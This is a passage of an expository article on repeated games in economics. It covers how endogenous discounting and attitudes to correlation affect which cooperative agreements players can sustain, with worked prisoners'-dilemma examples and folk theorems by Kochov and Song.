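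If impatience increases with consumption, players can do better than a single toss in every game in which no single outcome is best for everyone, and they don't always have to take turns to do so. Suppose permanent cooperation were worth 7 instead of 5, with the same discount factor of 0.92. The players could then let player 2 defect once at the start and both cooperate from then on, which gives player 2 a value of 7.3 and player 1 a value of 6.55. A single toss between permanent cooperation and permanent exploitation that also gave player 2 a value of 7.3 would leave player 1 with only 6.1.

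These agreements are fairly easy to enforce. In the turn-taking example, a player who refuses to cooperate when it is their turn gets 0 in that period and, if the other player then defects forever, 0 afterwards, while keeping the agreement is worth 5.86. Play is *efficient* if no alternative would help one player without hurting another. Kochov and Song find that, under increasing impatience, efficient play in the prisoners' dilemma eventually settles into cooperation or taking turns, unless one player exploits the other forever. An uneven agreement therefore becomes more equal over time, and if the players have a little patience, it is enough to check that nobody wants to deviate at the start.

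### When players like good periods to come together

Now suppose that patience rises with consumption. Each outcome has the same value as before if repeated forever, but the discount factor is 0.95 for a player who exploits the other, 0.93 under cooperation and 0.90 for a player who is exploited. These players are correlation loving, so they prefer a single toss that settles every period to a new toss each period.

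Consider an agreement that gives equal odds to mutual cooperation and to player 2 exploiting player 1:

| How the players decide | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One toss for all periods | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| A fresh toss each period | 0.88 | 7.08 |

The single toss is efficient, and both players expect more than their security level of 0. But if player 1 loses the toss, the agreement requires player 1 to cooperate forever with someone who always defects. Doing so is worth −2 to player 1, who will defect instead. More patience doesn't help, because the agreement offers player 1 no later reward, and no punishment can push player 1's payoff below 0.

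Fresh tosses avoid this problem because better periods can always follow a bad one. With the discount factors above, the threat of permanent mutual defection is enough to sustain them, but both players would prefer the single toss if they could commit to it. With a constant discount factor, both rows of the table would be 1.5 and 7.5, and players could replace the single toss with fresh ones and be no worse off. The standard folk theorem relies on spreading losses out like this, which correlation-loving players can't do without wasting utility.

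Kochov and Song prove that permanent cooperation is the only efficient outcome that players with these preferences can sustain in the prisoners' dilemma, however patient they are. In their 2020 paper, they add that even as patience increases, the values players can sustain stay a fixed distance from the efficient ones, except near permanent cooperation.

Differences in patience make efficient outcomes harder to sustain in games with more than two actions. A player who does better in one period becomes more patient, so efficiency requires giving that player more of the later rewards, which keeps the player patient. With discount factors of 0.95 and 0.90, the weight an efficient plan puts on the more patient player's utility, relative to the other's, almost triples in twenty periods. In two-player symmetric games, an efficient plan eventually gives one player their best possible outcome forever,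 unless the players have equal outcomes from the start. Lehrer and Pauzner found a similar process in 1999 for players with different but constant discount factors. The less patient of those players always ends up poor, while players with endogenous discounting can avoid this by agreeing on an equal outcome. But some games have no outcome that is both equal and efficient. In those games, players can't sustain any efficient outcome if one player's best outcome always pushes the other below their security level.

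The players may still sustain some gains from trade. Suppose they usually choose an outcome that favours player 2 without giving player 2 the maximum, and switch once, in some distant period, to an outcome that favours player 2 even more. Player 2 is more patient, so the distant gain matters more to player 2 than the distant loss does to player 1. With discount factors of 0.94 for player 2 and 0.92 for player 1, player 2 puts about 2.9 times as much weight as player 1 on a payoff 50 periods away. Player 1 will accept the bad period if the usual outcome is good enough to return to. This doesn't work in the prisoners' dilemma, where the only outcomes that create a difference in patience already give one player the maximum.

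How much these results matter in practice depends on how many people like correlation. Few participants in the Singapore experiment seemed to, which suggests the problem is uncommon, but their choices involved small sums of money rather than outcomes that could last a lifetime.

### What "patient enough" means

Proving a folk theorem requires a way to make players more patient without changing the rest of the game. With a constant discount factor, raising β towards 1 does this. When the discount factor varies, raising it can also change players' attitudes to correlation, and even their security levels. In the first example, impatience, measured by 1 − b, was 0.10 after the best outcome and 0.05 after the worst. Adding 0.04 to both discount factors would reduce these to 0.06 and 0.01. If the two outcomes were still worth 10 and −2 when repeated forever, fresh tosses between them would then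 be worth 8.29 instead of 6, so the players would also become more correlation averse.

Kochov and Song avoid this by shrinking all impatience in the same proportion:

b_λ(x) = λ + (1 − λ)b(x),

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the level of patience. They also multiply period utility by 1 − λ. With λ = 0.9, discount factors of 0.90 and 0.95 become 0.99 and 0.995. Fresh tosses are still worth 6, and no security level changes. If a player distinguishes at least three constant outcomes, this is the only way to vary patience that leaves the player's ranking of single and fresh tosses intact. Economists do something similar for players with different constant discount factors. For example, Sugaya (2015), in *Characterizing the limit set of perfect and public equilibrium payoffs*, lets all discount factors approach 1 while keeping the players' relative patience fixed.

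With this definition, Kochov and Song prove a folk theorem. For any ε > 0, sufficiently patient players can sustain every path of play that keeps each of them at least ε above their security level from every date onwards. The theorem covers both increasing and decreasing impatience. With more than two players, it also requires that no two of them rank all fresh-toss arrangements the same way. Otherwise, it might be impossible to punish one player without hurting another who has to carry out the punishment.

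The theorem is consistent with the failure of efficient agreements among correlation-loving players. In the *Supplement to "Intertemporal Hedging and Trade in Repeated Games with Recursive Utility"* (2023), Kochov and Song extend the theorem to plans that depend on earlier coin tosses, provided the margin holds after every possible result. The single toss in the example fails this condition because player 1 falls below the security level after losing.

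Greater patience removes some gains from trade but not others. As λ approaches 1 in the first example, taking turns becomes worth 6 to each player, the same as fresh tosses. But the players can still gain by dividing the benefits unevenly. Suppose player 2 defects alone for a long initial phase, after which they take turns. If the phase is long enough that player 1 puts a weight of 0.80 on the turn-taking, player 2, who is twice as impatient during the phase, puts a weight of 0.64 on it. The plan is then worth 4.4 to player 1 and 7.44 to player 2. Fresh tosses could also give player 2 7.44 by making player 2 more likely to defect, but player 1 would then get only 4.24.

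### When players can't see each other randomise

The 2023 theorem assumes that players can observe the odds with which others randomise, as well as the resulting actions. This assumption matters when the harshest punishment requires randomising. In a guessing game, for instance, a player who hides a coin in one hand can hold the opponent to an even chance only by choosing the hand at random. If others see only the chosen hand, the player could secretly pick whichever hand is more convenient. The problem doesn't arise in the prisoners' dilemma, where the harshest punishment is to defect, and Kochov and Song note that they don't need the assumption in such games.

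The usual solution is to compensate players later according to their actions, so that they are indifferent between the actions they are supposed to mix. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* points out that this compensation must be finely tuned to the discount factor. Endogenous discounting makes this harder because a player's action also affects how much they care about the later compensation.

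Kochov and Song (2025), in *The Folk Theorem with Endogenous Discounting and Unobserved Mixtures*, drop the assumption that players observe each other's randomisation and prove a folk theorem under a new condition on preferences. Players with time-separable utility and a common discount factor always satisfy this condition. With endogenous discounting, the condition is generic, meaning that it fails only in exceptional cases. Unobserved randomisation therefore rarely prevents the folk theorem from holding, even when patience varies during the game.

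### Attitudes to correlation without changing patience

The discount factor determines attitudes to correlation in the Uzawa–Epstein model, so Kochov and Song use Epstein–Zin preferences, which keep the discount factor constant, to isolate the effects of correlation.

Suppose that in each period one player consumes 16 and the other nothing. Both have an elasticity of intertemporal substitution of 2 and a discount factor of 0.9. The table gives the steady consumption that each player finds as good as each arrangement:

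| Relative risk aversion | One toss decides who gets 16 forever | Taking turns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 (correlation averse) | 2 for each | 4.43 for the first, 3.59 for the second |
| 0.5 (standard model) | 4 for each | 4.43 for the first, 3.59 for the second |
| 0 (correlation loving) | 8 for each | 4.43 for the first, 3.59 for the second |

Taking turns involves no uncertainty, so risk aversion doesn't affect its value. In the first row, both players gain from replacing the toss with turns even though they are always equally patient, so the gains from hedging don't depend on endogenous discounting. In the standard case, one player gains exactly as much utility as the other loses.

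The correlation-loving players in the last row prefer the toss. But if each could guarantee a steady consumption of 1 on their own, the loser of the toss would abandon the agreement, just as in the prisoners' dilemma. So a taste for correlation is enough to make some efficient agreements unsustainable, even when patience is constant.

The problem is less widespread with constant patience. If both outcomes of the toss left the loser above the security level, the loser would have no such reason to walk away. The efficient plan also wouldn't reduce the loser's consumption further over time, because the winner wouldn't become more patient. Endogenous discounting therefore creates the pressure towards either equal outcomes or the ruin of one player in this wider class of games.

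The two models also differ in how well fresh tosses work for very patient, correlation-averse players. With Epstein–Zin preferences that use power functions, Kochov and Song find that fresh tosses become almost efficient as β approaches 1, because good and bad periods offset each other almost perfectly. With endogenous discounting, as in the uneven agreement above, fresh tosses can remain inefficient at any level of patience, because they don't use the differences in patience that arise during play.
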